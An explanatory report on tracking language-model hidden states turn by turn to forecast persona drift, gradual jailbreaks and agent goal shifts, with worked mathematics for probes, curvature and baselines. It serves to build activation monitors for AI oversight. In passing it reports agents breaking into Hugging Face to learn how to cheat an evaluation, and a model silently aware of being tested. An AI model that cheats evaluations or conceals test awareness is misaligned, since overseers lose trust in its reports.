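# Geometry of hidden-state trajectories across long conversations and agent episodes

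## Hidden states, conversations as paths, and the question of prediction

A large language model produces text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next. Each computation passes through an internal state, a long list of numbers that anyone running the model on their own machines can save. Saving one list per exchange over a long conversation gives an ordered series of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have begun to treat this series as a path whose speed and direction they can measure. This work is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Its practical aim is to give early warning of changes in behaviour, since the path might change visibly before the behaviour does.

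### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how the model processes each one. The model first turns the token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose weights are free to download. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second component, the multi-layer perceptron, combines and enriches the information in the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token from those probabilities.

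The attention and feed-forward components in each layer read a token's vector, compute something from it and add the result back in, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. The running sum that builds up from the first layer to the last is called the residual stream, and every token has its own. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. *VISIT* (2023) writes it with two indices, one for the layer and one for the token; many other papers call the same vector an activation. A conversation of 1,000 tokens in an 80-layer model produces 80,000 hidden states, so anyone who wants to draw a path through the conversation has to discard most of them or average them.

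Attention connects a token's hidden state to the conversation before it. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes a key, which indexes the kind of information available there, and a value, which holds the information. The model stores both. For a later token, the head computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and adds the corresponding values to that token's residual stream in proportion to the match. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a limit on this process: a head at layer 3 can draw only on what earlier tokens held at that same depth. Beckmann and Butlin give the example "Michael Jordan plays". One head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the perceptron layers combine the two names and retrieve the sport. Another head carries the sport to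 "plays", and the model predicts "basketball".

In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token receives 64,000 links from earlier tokens (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers. A hidden state late in a conversation can therefore hold a good deal of the conversation's history. If a user mentioned a bereavement in the second exchange, some trace of it may well be present in the state at the twelfth. A predictor that reads only the twelfth state can still use information from earlier exchanges, so it is a much harder baseline for path-based methods to beat than it first appears.

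Attention works the same way on text the model receives as on text it writes, so a researcher with the weights and a saved transcript can recover the hidden states by running the transcript through the model.

### Directions, probes and steering

People can't read meaning directly from a list of several thousand numbers, so researchers usually rely on the finding that many concepts correspond to directions in the space. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Story So Far* gives a toy example with three neurons. A researcher has the model process text about cats in various contexts, averages the resulting states and gets, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from the origin to that point is a candidate for the cat direction. In practice, researchers often subtract a second average, taken over text without the concept, to cancel out what the two sets of text have in common. The resulting vector is a concept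 direction, with one end corresponding to the presence of the concept and the other to its absence.

A projection measures how far a given state lies along such a direction. Geometrically, it is the position where a perpendicular from the state meets the line along that direction. To calculate it, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds the products and divides by the length of the direction. For the state (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) and the cat direction above, the products sum to 0.47, the direction has length 0.87, and the projection is 0.54. The large middle entry, 0.9, has no effect because the cat direction does not involve that neuron. A projection discards almost all the information in a state, which makes it useful but also dangerous.

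A linear probe is a small classifier trained to extract the same kind of information. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and converts the sum into a probability. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) credits the technique to Alain and Bengio. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and paired each with both possible answers. They recorded the hidden state of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, at the answer token, and fitted a logistic regression to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, holding out a tenth of the questions for testing. The fitted weights define a direction in the hidden-state space, so probes and concept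 directions are closely related.

A successful probe shows that information can be read from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. A probe that works at the start of a conversation may also give wrong results for the same model twenty exchanges later.

A snapshot probe reads only the hidden state at one moment. A pooled probe reads an average or maximum of the states over many tokens. It uses more of the conversation, but it has no information about the order of the states, because shuffling them would not change its output.

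Researchers can change hidden states as well as read them. In steering, they add or subtract a multiple of a concept direction while the model runs and observe how the text changes. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a direction for the helpful-assistant character that developers train into their models. The researchers told Qwen 3 32B, a model from Alibaba, to act as a debugger and asked for its name. Without steering, it answered that it was Qwen, a large language model. When they pushed its states away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. This suggests that the direction influences the character the model adopts, rather than only correlating with it.

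### Scoring a forecast

A predictor gives each conversation a score, and a higher score means bad behaviour is more likely. Suppose three conversations that go wrong score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four that stay harmless score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing every bad conversation with every harmless one makes twelve pairs, and the bad conversation has the higher score in ten of them. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is that fraction, 10/12 or about 0.83. Random guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

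AUROC measures only ranking. A deployed monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. With a threshold of 0.5, the predictor above flags two of the three bad conversations and one of the four harmless ones, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it flags, is 25 percent.

When bad cases are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If a service has 100,000 conversations a day and 100 of them go wrong, a monitor that catches 80 of those with a false-positive rate of 1 percent will raise 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A paper that reports an AUROC but no false-positive rate has not yet shown that anyone could act on the alarms.

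### From states to a path

The natural unit of a conversation is the turn, which consists of one user message and the model's reply. For an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, the natural unit is one observation from the environment, such as the output of a command, and the action that follows. Lampinen and colleagues also count a message and its reply as one turn, and they number the empty prompt before the first message as turn 0.

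To build a path, a researcher chooses a layer and averages the hidden states of some tokens in each turn. A twenty-turn conversation becomes a sequence of twenty vectors, $h_1$ to $h_{20}$. Lu and colleagues did this for a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress, then projected each vector onto one direction, so that the path became a line on a chart. Keeping the whole vectors allows other measurements, such as how far the state moves from one turn to the next and whether it keeps moving in the same direction.

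Papers use the word "trajectory" for three different things, and a result about one need not hold for another. Some papers follow a single token up through the layers, which in Llama 3 70B gives 80 points, all from the computation of one next token. Others fix the layer and follow the state from token to token through a single reply. A 300-token reply gives 300 points, and much of the movement may come only from the change of words. This report is about the third kind, change over turns, with one vector for each exchange or agent step. "Trajectory" on its own has this meaning here.

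### Does the path help?

Three kinds of behavioural change have drawn researchers to these paths.

Persona drift is a model's slide out of its usual character into harmful or bizarre behaviour. Lu and colleagues track it by projection onto their assistant axis. They often found it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in ones where users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings.

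A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. A gradual jailbreak spreads the attempt over many turns, and no single message looks like an attack. Slow escalation by the user was one of the common sources of persona drift in the same researchers' case studies, so gradual jailbreaks and persona drift overlap.

A goal shift occurs when an agent stops working on its assigned task and works toward something else, such as a high score by cheating. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, describes an extreme case in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). It reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

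All of these can take time to develop, but a monitor may not need to watch the path, because the current state may already contain everything in the history that matters. The claim to test is that knowing the path improves the forecast of what the model does next, even when the current state is known. Let $y$ indicate whether the behaviour occurs within the next few turns. One predictor estimates $P(y \mid h_t)$ from the current state alone, and another estimates $P(y \mid h_1, \ldots, h_t)$ from the whole sequence. Both are trained on the same conversations and tested on new ones. The claim holds if the second predictor does better by more than chance would explain, and if its advantage does not come only from knowing how many turns have passed.

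In two hypothetical groups of conversations, every conversation reaches the same hidden state at turn 10. In one group the state moved there in ten small steps, and in the other it stayed the same for nine turns and then jumped. A snapshot probe reads only the state at turn 10, so it must give them all the same score. If 30 percent of the conversations with small steps go on to produce a harmful reply and only 10 percent of those with a jump do, knowing the path improves the prediction. If the figure is 20 percent in both groups, knowing whether the state moved in small steps or jumped does not improve it.

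The right baseline for a trajectory feature is a snapshot probe, not chance (an AUROC of 0.5). When a feature has an AUROC of 0.80 and a snapshot probe reaches 0.85 on the same conversations, the feature is useful only if adding it to the probe raises the AUROC above 0.85.

The answer matters to developers because they have started to rely on monitors of models' internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more of its effort into these monitors because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

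Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model learns to describe a hidden state in words, a second copy learns to rebuild the state from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model's internal state suggested it was aware of being tested, although its text never mentioned this. According to Lindsey, the team does not yet consider its monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

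OpenAI also uses activation probes in its internal monitoring system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes them as the lowest layer, below a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders. The British government's AI Security Institute cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

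For whoever builds that lowest layer, the choice between a snapshot and a path depends partly on the resources each needs. A snapshot probe needs nothing from earlier turns, while a trajectory monitor has to keep at least one vector, or a running summary, for every open conversation and match it to the right one when the next message arrives. The extra storage and matching could be worthwhile if they lead to fewer false alarms or a longer lead time, which is the number of turns between the alarm and the behaviour. An alarm at turn 8 about a harmful reply at turn 12 leaves four turns in which to send the conversation to a reviewer, whereas an alarm on the harmful reply itself leaves none.

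## Choosing which tokens, layers and turns to record

Depending on the method, reducing a turn to a single vector can create movement unrelated to the model's behaviour or smooth away movement that matters.

### Token position

The earliest useful reading comes at the last token of the user's message, before the model starts its reply. Liang, Yu and colleagues (*Geometry of Divergence*, 2026) record agents' hidden states at this position during maths, coding and customer-service tasks. Kulkarni (*Latent Adversarial Detection*, 2026) uses the same position to detect jailbreaks spread over many turns. Lu and colleagues instead average over all the tokens of the reply. This average describes how the model is answering, but it can't be computed until the reply is complete, so an alarm based on it comes later.

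The fullest comparison of token positions comes from a study of single responses, *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026). It covers seven models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Probes used the hidden states of the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. One probe read only the last token, another read the average over all tokens, and a third used a running maximum. For the running maximum, a small network turns each token's hidden state into a list of features, and the probe keeps the highest value each feature has reached so far. Four kinds of training data and seven models gave 28 combinations. The table gives the mean AUROC over the seven models, multiplied by 100.

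| Training data for the probe | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled prompts and responses set in a fixed template | 70.5 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Labelled responses alone, set in a template | 53.3 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Labelled examples as ordinary chat messages | 78.7 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| The model's own reasoning, labelled by its answer | 85.5 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| All 28 combinations | 72.0 | 91.3 | 92.5 |

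The last-token probe scored below both pooled probes in all 28 combinations. Its output, a probability between 0 and 1, was also unsteady, moving by 0.26 on average from one token to the next.

The choice between average and maximum pooling is much less clear. The maximum probe did better in 18 of the 28 combinations, by 1.1 points on average, but this could be because it uses a different kind of classifier. It is a neural network with tens of millions of parameters, while the average and last-token probes share a simpler statistical classifier.

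Comparing the last token with the average is fairer, and the gap between them depends heavily on the training data. The gap is 31 points when the probe is trained on templated responses and 10 when it is trained on the model's own reasoning. Much of the last token's weakness therefore seems to come from poor transfer between kinds of text.

Reading the last token once per turn is still an option. The jumps of 0.26 arise as the reading passes from word to word within a text, but a once-per-turn reading can be taken at the same place every time. Chat models receive a conversation in a chat template, which adds special markers to show who is speaking, and the markers after each user message are always the same. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studied three models for signs of cheating. In one of them, the paper's concept direction worked only at the turn boundary.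 For the other two, the researchers averaged over the model's turn.

Pooling should restart with each turn. If a running average covers the whole conversation and the turns are equally long, turn 20 has a weight of only one twentieth when it is added, so the path slows down even if the hidden states keep changing just as much. With a running maximum, no feature can decrease, so every step has only zero or positive entries. Two such steps can't point in opposing directions, so the path can't turn back even if the hidden states return to earlier values.

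### Layer

Most studies read one layer at or somewhat above the middle of the model. Lu and colleagues use the middle layer, and Kulkarni reads layer 40 of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B. Liang and colleagues read layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 42 of 64 in Qwen3-32B.

Within that range, the exact layer seems to matter little for reading a concept. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested every layer of a 32-layer model separately. Their pooled harmfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.64 at the first layer and 0.94 at layer 8, stayed between 0.94 and 0.95 up to layer 24, and fell to 0.91 at the last layer. Lampinen and colleagues could read factuality reliably from about a third of the way up the model.

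Researchers should choose the layer on data kept out of the final test, since the best of 64 layers will look good partly by luck. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built their direction from short stories about tasks going well or badly, then tested each layer on held-out stories. Accuracy peaked at layer 51 in Qwen3.6-27B, 40 in Gemma-4-31B and 16 in GPT-OSS-20B. Lampinen and colleagues scored each layer on held-out general questions, both with an empty context and after the prompts they meant to study. This guards against picking a layer that works only at the start of a conversation.

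There is less evidence on how the choice of layer affects the path itself. Kulkarni compared layers in four models and found that detection accuracy varied by less than 1.2 points. But the classifier received both the whole hidden state and five numbers describing the path, so either input could have compensated if the layer was a poor choice for the other. Saving two or three layers and naming one in advance as the main one is an easy precaution.

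### Normalisation and rounding

The raw distance between two hidden states depends on their size, which differs between models and usually grows with depth because every layer adds to the residual stream. A raw distance of 40 in Gemma therefore can't be compared with one of 40 in Llama. Kulkarni uses raw distances, which works because each classifier serves one model at one layer.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues report projections as a percentage of the state's norm (its length as a vector). This makes values easier to compare, but dividing each state by its own norm can create drift even when the projection hasn't changed. For example, a state with a norm of 100 and a projection of 5 has a reading of 5 percent. If the norm doubles at the next turn and the projection stays at 5, the reading falls to 2.5 percent.

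Dividing by a constant avoids the problem. Lu and colleagues scale their steering vectors by the average norm at the chosen layer, measured on a large set of real chatbot conversations. The same constant would work for distances. Each state's norm is worth saving separately so that readers can check whether an apparent drift is only a change in size.

Rounding spoiled one published comparison. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. In an earlier version of their paper, Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran the average-pooling probe in this format, and it scored near chance. The probe compares two scores in the thousands that differ by about 1, but neighbouring bfloat16 values of that size are 8 to 16 apart. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same probe reached the 91.3 in the table. A step between turns is also a small difference between large numbers,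 so it needs 32-bit arithmetic too. Kulkarni converts every state to 32 bits on extraction, after finding that converting to the other common 16-bit format turned some values into infinity.

### One state per turn, from one speaker

In the agent tasks that Liang and colleagues studied, failed runs were longer than successful ones because the agents retried and stalled. A longer path bends and spreads more whatever the outcome, so they take one state per turn and compare runs turn by turn. This keeps a wordy turn from counting more than a short one. The number of turns still matters, although they write that the method removes the effect of length. A 30-turn run has 30 states and a 10-turn run has 10, and any feature that adds up over turns will reflect that difference.

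The states also have to come from the same speaker, because hidden states encode who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) shows this with linear probes, trained at each layer to identify the role from a single token's hidden state. The training data was ordinary web text placed between the markers for a system prompt, a user, the model's reasoning, its reply or a tool's output. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) uses the same design with 700 web documents, keeping each text constant while changing the role so that the probe cannot rely on the topic.

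Mixing speakers therefore creates false movement. As a simplification, treat a hidden state as the sum of a part for the content, $c_t$, and a part for the role, $r$. If a recording takes a user token at turn 1, a tool token at turn 2 and a user token at turn 3, and the content stays the same, the steps are

$$h_2 - h_1 = r_{\text{tool}} - r_{\text{user}}, \qquad h_3 - h_2 = r_{\text{user}} - r_{\text{tool}}.$$

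The second step exactly reverses the first, so the agent appears to keep changing direction when only the speaker has changed. An agent that alternates between calling tools and talking to a customer would produce this pattern repeatedly.

There are two remedies. One is to record the hidden state at the marker that opens the model's turn, which is the same token whether a user or a tool spoke last. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because attention still brings in information from just before the marker. The other is to average over only the model's own tokens, with separate averages for its reasoning and its replies, since the role probes also treat those as separate roles.

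### When the context changes midway

Long agent runs produce more text than a model can read at once, so the software around the agent shortens the history, a step called compaction. It may delete old material by a fixed rule, such as clearing the results of past tool calls, or have the model write a summary. Summaries are the default in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that compaction usually starts when the context window is 90 to 95 percent full, after which the agent continues from a fresh context containing the summary and perhaps some recent turns or open files.

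*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90 to 99 percent of the tokens, and that what survives can differ from run to run. As *Slipstream* (2026) describes, the agent then treats the summary as the actual history. The hidden states just before and after compaction come from almost entirely different texts, so the step between them may be the longest in the run even if the agent's plan doesn't change.

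*RECAP* (2026), which is about training agents to write better summaries, treats a run with several compactions as a series of separate segments. One can do the same when recording hidden states by logging every compaction, starting a new segment there and excluding the step across the break from any total. To measure the break, one can feed the model the same next observation twice, once after the old context and once after the compacted one, and take the distance between the two states.

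Compaction also makes it harder to recover hidden states from logs. Running the full log through the model gives the states of an agent with its whole history in context, not the states the agent actually had after compaction. The log therefore has to preserve the context at each step. Truncation in research code can cause the same problem. Kulkarni cuts inputs at 4,096 tokens, so in longer conversations the later states no longer reflect the whole history.

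### Text the model wrote and text replayed into it

Lu and colleagues had each model they studied write its own side of the conversation while another model played the user. Kulkarni had Qwen3-235B write both sides of nearly 2,000 conversations, then ran the transcripts through four other models. Replaying transcripts this way takes little compute and works on old logs. It also gives every model the same text, so differences between their hidden-state trajectories come from the models.

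Replaying an existing conversation seems to be a fair substitute for having the model write its own replies when studying how hidden states change. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation about consciousness that Gemma had not written, then gave Gemma the same user messages and let it write its own replies. The factuality readings changed in a similar way both times, but they tested this on only one conversation and describe the similarity as qualitative.

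Replay has a more basic limit for predicting behaviour, because the model only reads a script and takes no actions of its own. Kulkarni's labels mark the turns at which the script becomes an attack, so a probe trained on them can detect an attack in progress but cannot show whether Gemma or Llama would have complied. Predicting a model's next action requires conversations in which that model acted.

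### Hidden states and text embeddings

Text embeddings are also vectors, and a series of them also forms a path, but a separate model computes them from the text alone. They represent the meaning of what the speakers wrote, whichever model wrote it, and don't measure the internal state of the model in the conversation. Kulkarni draws this contrast with DeepContext, a jailbreak detector that tracks embeddings from turn to turn and so works on models whose weights are secret.

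Lu and colleagues embedded 15,000 user messages with a small separate model and used the embeddings to predict where the next reply would fall along their assistant axis. The embeddings explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in position, so more than half of the variation along this axis could be estimated from the user's latest message alone, without reading the model's hidden states.

The same embeddings explained only 10 percent of the variance in the change from the previous reply. A change depends on two replies, but the regression used only the message before the second, so the low figure does not establish that changes in hidden states carry information the text embeddings lack. A fair test would also include the message before the first reply. Until someone runs it, a study that claims an advantage for hidden-state paths should build the same path from text embeddings and report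 both.

### A recording plan for 20 turns

Suppose we record a 20-turn conversation with Llama 3.1 70B, using layer 40 as the main layer and layers 32 and 48 as checks. At each turn and layer, we save the hidden state at the marker that opens the model's reply and the average hidden state over the reply. The average is steadier, but the state at the marker is available in time to stop the reply. This gives 20 × 2 × 3 = 120 vectors of 8,192 numbers each, or 983,040 numbers, which take up 3.9 megabytes at four bytes each.

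| Recording | Vectors | Storage at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker, one layer | 20 | 0.66 MB |
| Opening marker and reply average, one layer | 40 | 1.3 MB |
| Opening marker and reply average, three layers | 120 | 3.9 MB |
| Every token at all 80 layers, at 400 tokens per turn | 640,000 | 21 GB |

A single pass over the finished transcript gives all 120 vectors, because later turns cannot change earlier states. Some chat templates delete the model's old reasoning whenever a new message arrives, so they need a separate pass for each turn.

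The record also includes the turn number, the token count, the norm of each state, the last speaker before the reply and a flag for any compaction. Text embeddings of the 20 user messages, at 1,024 numbers each, add 82 kilobytes. A thousand such conversations take about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, and anyone can try new path measurements on them without rerunning the model.

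## Measuring speed, path length and change of direction

If one vector is saved per turn, every common measure of a path can be computed by subtracting vectors and taking lengths and angles. The results are easy to misread because the speed, path length and typical change of direction are often far from zero even in a conversation where nothing of interest happens.

### Distances

Call the states $h_1, \ldots, h_T$. The step into turn $t$ is

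$$v_t = h_t - h_{t-1},$$

and its length $\lVert v_t \rVert$ is the speed. Acceleration is the difference between two successive steps, $a_t = v_t - v_{t-1}$. It is a vector, so it can be large while the speed stays constant, as in a car that takes a bend at a steady 50 kilometres an hour.

The sum of the speeds is the path length. The straight-line distance from the first state to the latest one is the net displacement, and directness is the ratio of the two:

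$$L_t = \sum_{i=2}^{t} \lVert v_i \rVert, \qquad D_t = \lVert h_t - h_1 \rVert, \qquad \text{directness} = \frac{D_t}{L_t}.$$

A straight path has a directness of 1. A path that wanders or returns to its start has a directness near 0.

For example, a trajectory in two dimensions might pass through the states (0, 0), (3, 4), (6, 8) and (6, 3). The steps are (3, 4), (3, 4) and (0, −5), each of length 5, so the path length is 15. The net displacement is $\sqrt{6^2 + 3^2} \approx 6.7$, so the directness is $6.7/15 \approx 0.45$. The speed never changes, so a monitor that tracked only speed would not detect the sharp turn at (6, 8). The turn does show up in the acceleration, which is zero at first and then (−3, −9), with a length of about 9.5.

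### Changes of direction

The step cosine compares each step with the one before it:

$$c_t = \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t-1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert \, \lVert v_{t-1} \rVert}.$$

The cosine between consecutive steps is 1 when the path continues straight, 0 when it turns at a right angle and −1 when it reverses. In the example, the first value is 1 and the second is (3 × 0 + 4 × −5) / (5 × 5) = −0.8. The measure needs three states, so the first value comes at turn 3. It ignores step length, so a reversal between two tiny steps counts as much as one between two long ones.

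Papers use the word "curvature" for several different quantities, some of which rise as a path bends while others fall. Liang and colleagues use "temporal curvature" for the step cosine itself, so a sharper bend gives a lower value. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, use the angle between the steps, which rises from 0 to 180 degrees. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, use Menger curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive states. If $A$ is the area of the triangle that the three states form, then

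$$\kappa_t = \frac{4A}{\lVert h_{t-1} - h_{t-2} \rVert \, \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert \, \lVert h_t - h_{t-2} \rVert}.$$

The last three states of the example form a triangle with sides 5, 5 and 3.16 and area 7.5, so their Menger curvature is (4 × 7.5) / (5 × 5 × 3.16), or about 0.38.

Menger curvature depends on scale, so doubling every coordinate halves the curvature even though the path keeps the same shape. It can also miss a reversal. The states (0, 0), (0, 5) and (0, 2) lie on one line, so their Menger curvature is 0, the same as for a path that never turns. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, first rescale every step to length 1, which removes both problems. The result equals $\sqrt{2(1 - c_t)}$, so at any one bend it holds the same information as the step cosine.

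| Name in the paper | Quantity | Straight on | Full reversal | Bend at (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal curvature (Liang and colleagues) | Step cosine | 1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Curvature (Hosseini and Fedorenko) | Angle between steps | 0° | 180° | 143° |
| Menger curvature (Zhou and colleagues) | 1 / radius of circle | 0 | 0, or undefined if the steps are equally long | 0.38 |
| Menger curvature (Hosseini and colleagues) | The same, after rescaling steps to length 1 | 0 | Approaches 2 | 1.90 |

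*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) measures a bend by the error of a straight-line forecast. The method fits a line to the last three states, extends it by one step and takes the distance to the state that follows. In the example, the extended line reaches (9, 12) but the next state is (6, 3), so the error is 9.5. This error depends on speed as well as direction.

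### Spread and projection

Dispersion measures how widely the states so far lie around their average $\bar{h}_t$:

$$V_t = \frac{1}{t-1} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert h_i - \bar{h}_t \rVert^2.$$

Liang and colleagues compute the dispersion for the first two states, the first three and so on, then fit a straight line through the values. The path is spreading out if the slope is positive and contracting if it is negative. In the example, the dispersion is 12.5, then 25, then 19.2. The last step brings the path back toward its middle, but the slope is still positive (3.3) because the line is fitted to the whole history. The slope therefore responds slowly to recent changes.

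A projection reduces each state to one number before any of these measurements, so the choice of direction determines which turns are visible. On the direction (0, 1), the four states become 0, 4, 8 and 3, a rise followed by a partial fall. On the direction (1, 0), they become 0, 3, 6 and 6, a rise followed by a halt, and the reversal is not visible.

### Baselines for an uneventful conversation

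On a straight path, every step cosine is 1. In a random walk, the average step cosine is 0 because each step is independent of the one before and has no preferred direction.

Conversations probably resemble neither. A more realistic model has a fixed point $m$, set by the system prompt and the general topic, and a deviation from it, $x_t = h_t - m$. At each turn the state keeps a fraction $\varphi$ of its previous deviation, with $\varphi$ between 0 and 1, and the new message adds something unrelated:

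$$x_t = \varphi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Let $r^2$ be the average squared length of a deviation once the process has settled. Two deviations one turn apart then have an average dot product of $\varphi r^2$, and two that are two turns apart have $\varphi^2 r^2$. Multiplying out two successive steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}[v_t \cdot v_{t-1}] = \mathbb{E}[(x_t - x_{t-1}) \cdot (x_{t-1} - x_{t-2})] = (\varphi - \varphi^2 - 1 + \varphi)\, r^2 = -(1-\varphi)^2 r^2.$$

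The average squared length of a step is $2(1 - \varphi) r^2$. Dividing the first by the second gives the step cosine, approximately, when the variation spreads over many dimensions:

$$c \approx -\frac{1-\varphi}{2}.$$

With $\varphi = 0$, the states are independent noise around a fixed point and the step cosine is −1/2. With $\varphi = 0.5$ it is −0.25, and as $\varphi$ approaches 1 it approaches 0, the value for a random walk. The cosine is negative because the middle state ends the first step and starts the second. For example, if an unusual message pushes the state outward at turn 7, the state comes back at turn 8 when the next message is ordinary.

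Liang and colleagues found negative median step cosines in most of their combinations of task and model, with lower averages in failed runs. They interpret a negative value as an update that reverses the previous one. An agent whose state simply reflected each new message would also produce negative values, without reversing any plan.

Path length, like any measure summed over turns, also depends on the number of turns. Under independent noise, each step is about $1.41r$ long. If $r$ is 10, the path length is about 127 for a 10-turn conversation and about 410 for a 30-turn one. This confound matters because researchers use path length as a signal of gradual jailbreaks.

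Dividing by path length does not solve the problem, because directness also depends on the number of turns. It falls as a random walk or a noisy conversation gets longer. The table gives approximate values in a high-dimensional space, where $n$ is the number of steps and $s$ is the length of each step.

| Path | Step cosine | Path length | Net displacement | Directness at 10 turns | Directness at 20 turns | Dispersion |
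|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1 | $ns$ | $ns$ | 1 | 1 | Grows ever faster |
| Random walk | 0 | $ns$ | $s\sqrt{n}$ | 0.33 | 0.23 | Grows steadily |
| Independent noise | −0.50 | $1.41nr$ | $1.41r$ | 0.11 | 0.05 | Constant |
| Independent noise plus a drift of $0.3r$ per turn | −0.44 | $1.45nr$ | $r\sqrt{0.09n^2 + 2}$ | 0.23 | 0.21 | Grows ever faster |

The step cosine detects slow drift poorly, as the last row shows. Over 20 turns the centre of the path moves by $5.7r$, far beyond the range of the noise, but the step cosine rises only from −0.50 to −0.44. Directness changes much more, but a random walk of the same length has almost the same directness. The two measures together distinguish the cases, because the random walk has a step cosine of 0.

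A projection on the right direction would detect the same drift much more easily. If the noise spreads evenly over 1,000 dimensions, only about $0.03r$ of it falls along the drift, and the projection moves by ten times that amount at every turn. Measures that use the whole vector also include the noise from the other 999 dimensions, which is a strong reason to prefer a concept direction when a reliable one is available.

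Individual cosines also vary by chance. Barenholtz gives the average size of the cosine between two random vectors in 768 dimensions, ignoring its sign, as 0.029. Real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller. Hosseini and colleagues estimate it as

$$ED = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th main axis of variation. Applied to the steps, this gives a typical chance cosine of about $1/\sqrt{ED}$. With an effective dimension of 25, values of 0.2 in either direction are ordinary, and a single reading of −0.2 says very little.

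One common control is to shuffle the turns and measure again. After shuffling, a perfectly straight path has an average step cosine of about −1/3, and a path that spreads over many dimensions has one of about −1/2. A random walk has an average of 0, so it differs clearly from its shuffled version even though none of its steps helps to predict the next. A higher average than the shuffled version's therefore shows that the order of the states matters, but not that the path has a consistent direction. A simulated random walk with the same step lengths is a useful second control.

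### Smooth curves from random walks

Plots cause a different kind of error. Papers often plot a path on the first two axes found by principal component analysis (PCA), which are the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied how such plots look when the path has no structure. They were studying neural network weights during training, but the mathematics applies to any path with many more dimensions than steps, such as a conversation of 20 turns in 8,192 dimensions.

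For a long random walk, they proved that the $k$-th axis accounts for a share of the variance equal to

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

In a random walk, the first axis accounts for 61 percent of the variance and the second for 15 percent. Finding three quarters of the variance in two dimensions therefore does not by itself show that a path has a simple structure.

The shape of the plot is just as misleading. After $t$ of $n$ steps, the walk's position along the $k$-th axis is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t / n)$. It therefore moves smoothly from one end of the first axis to the other while going out and back along the second. Plotted together, these two coordinates trace a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely. On a plot of a conversation, this arc would look like a steady departure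 with a turning point halfway through.

The arc appears because PCA fits its axes to the path being plotted. Zhou and colleagues illustrate reasoning paths with PCA plots, but their main comparisons use other measurements. Anyone drawing conclusions from a plot can fit the axes to other conversations or plot a simulated random walk beside the real path.

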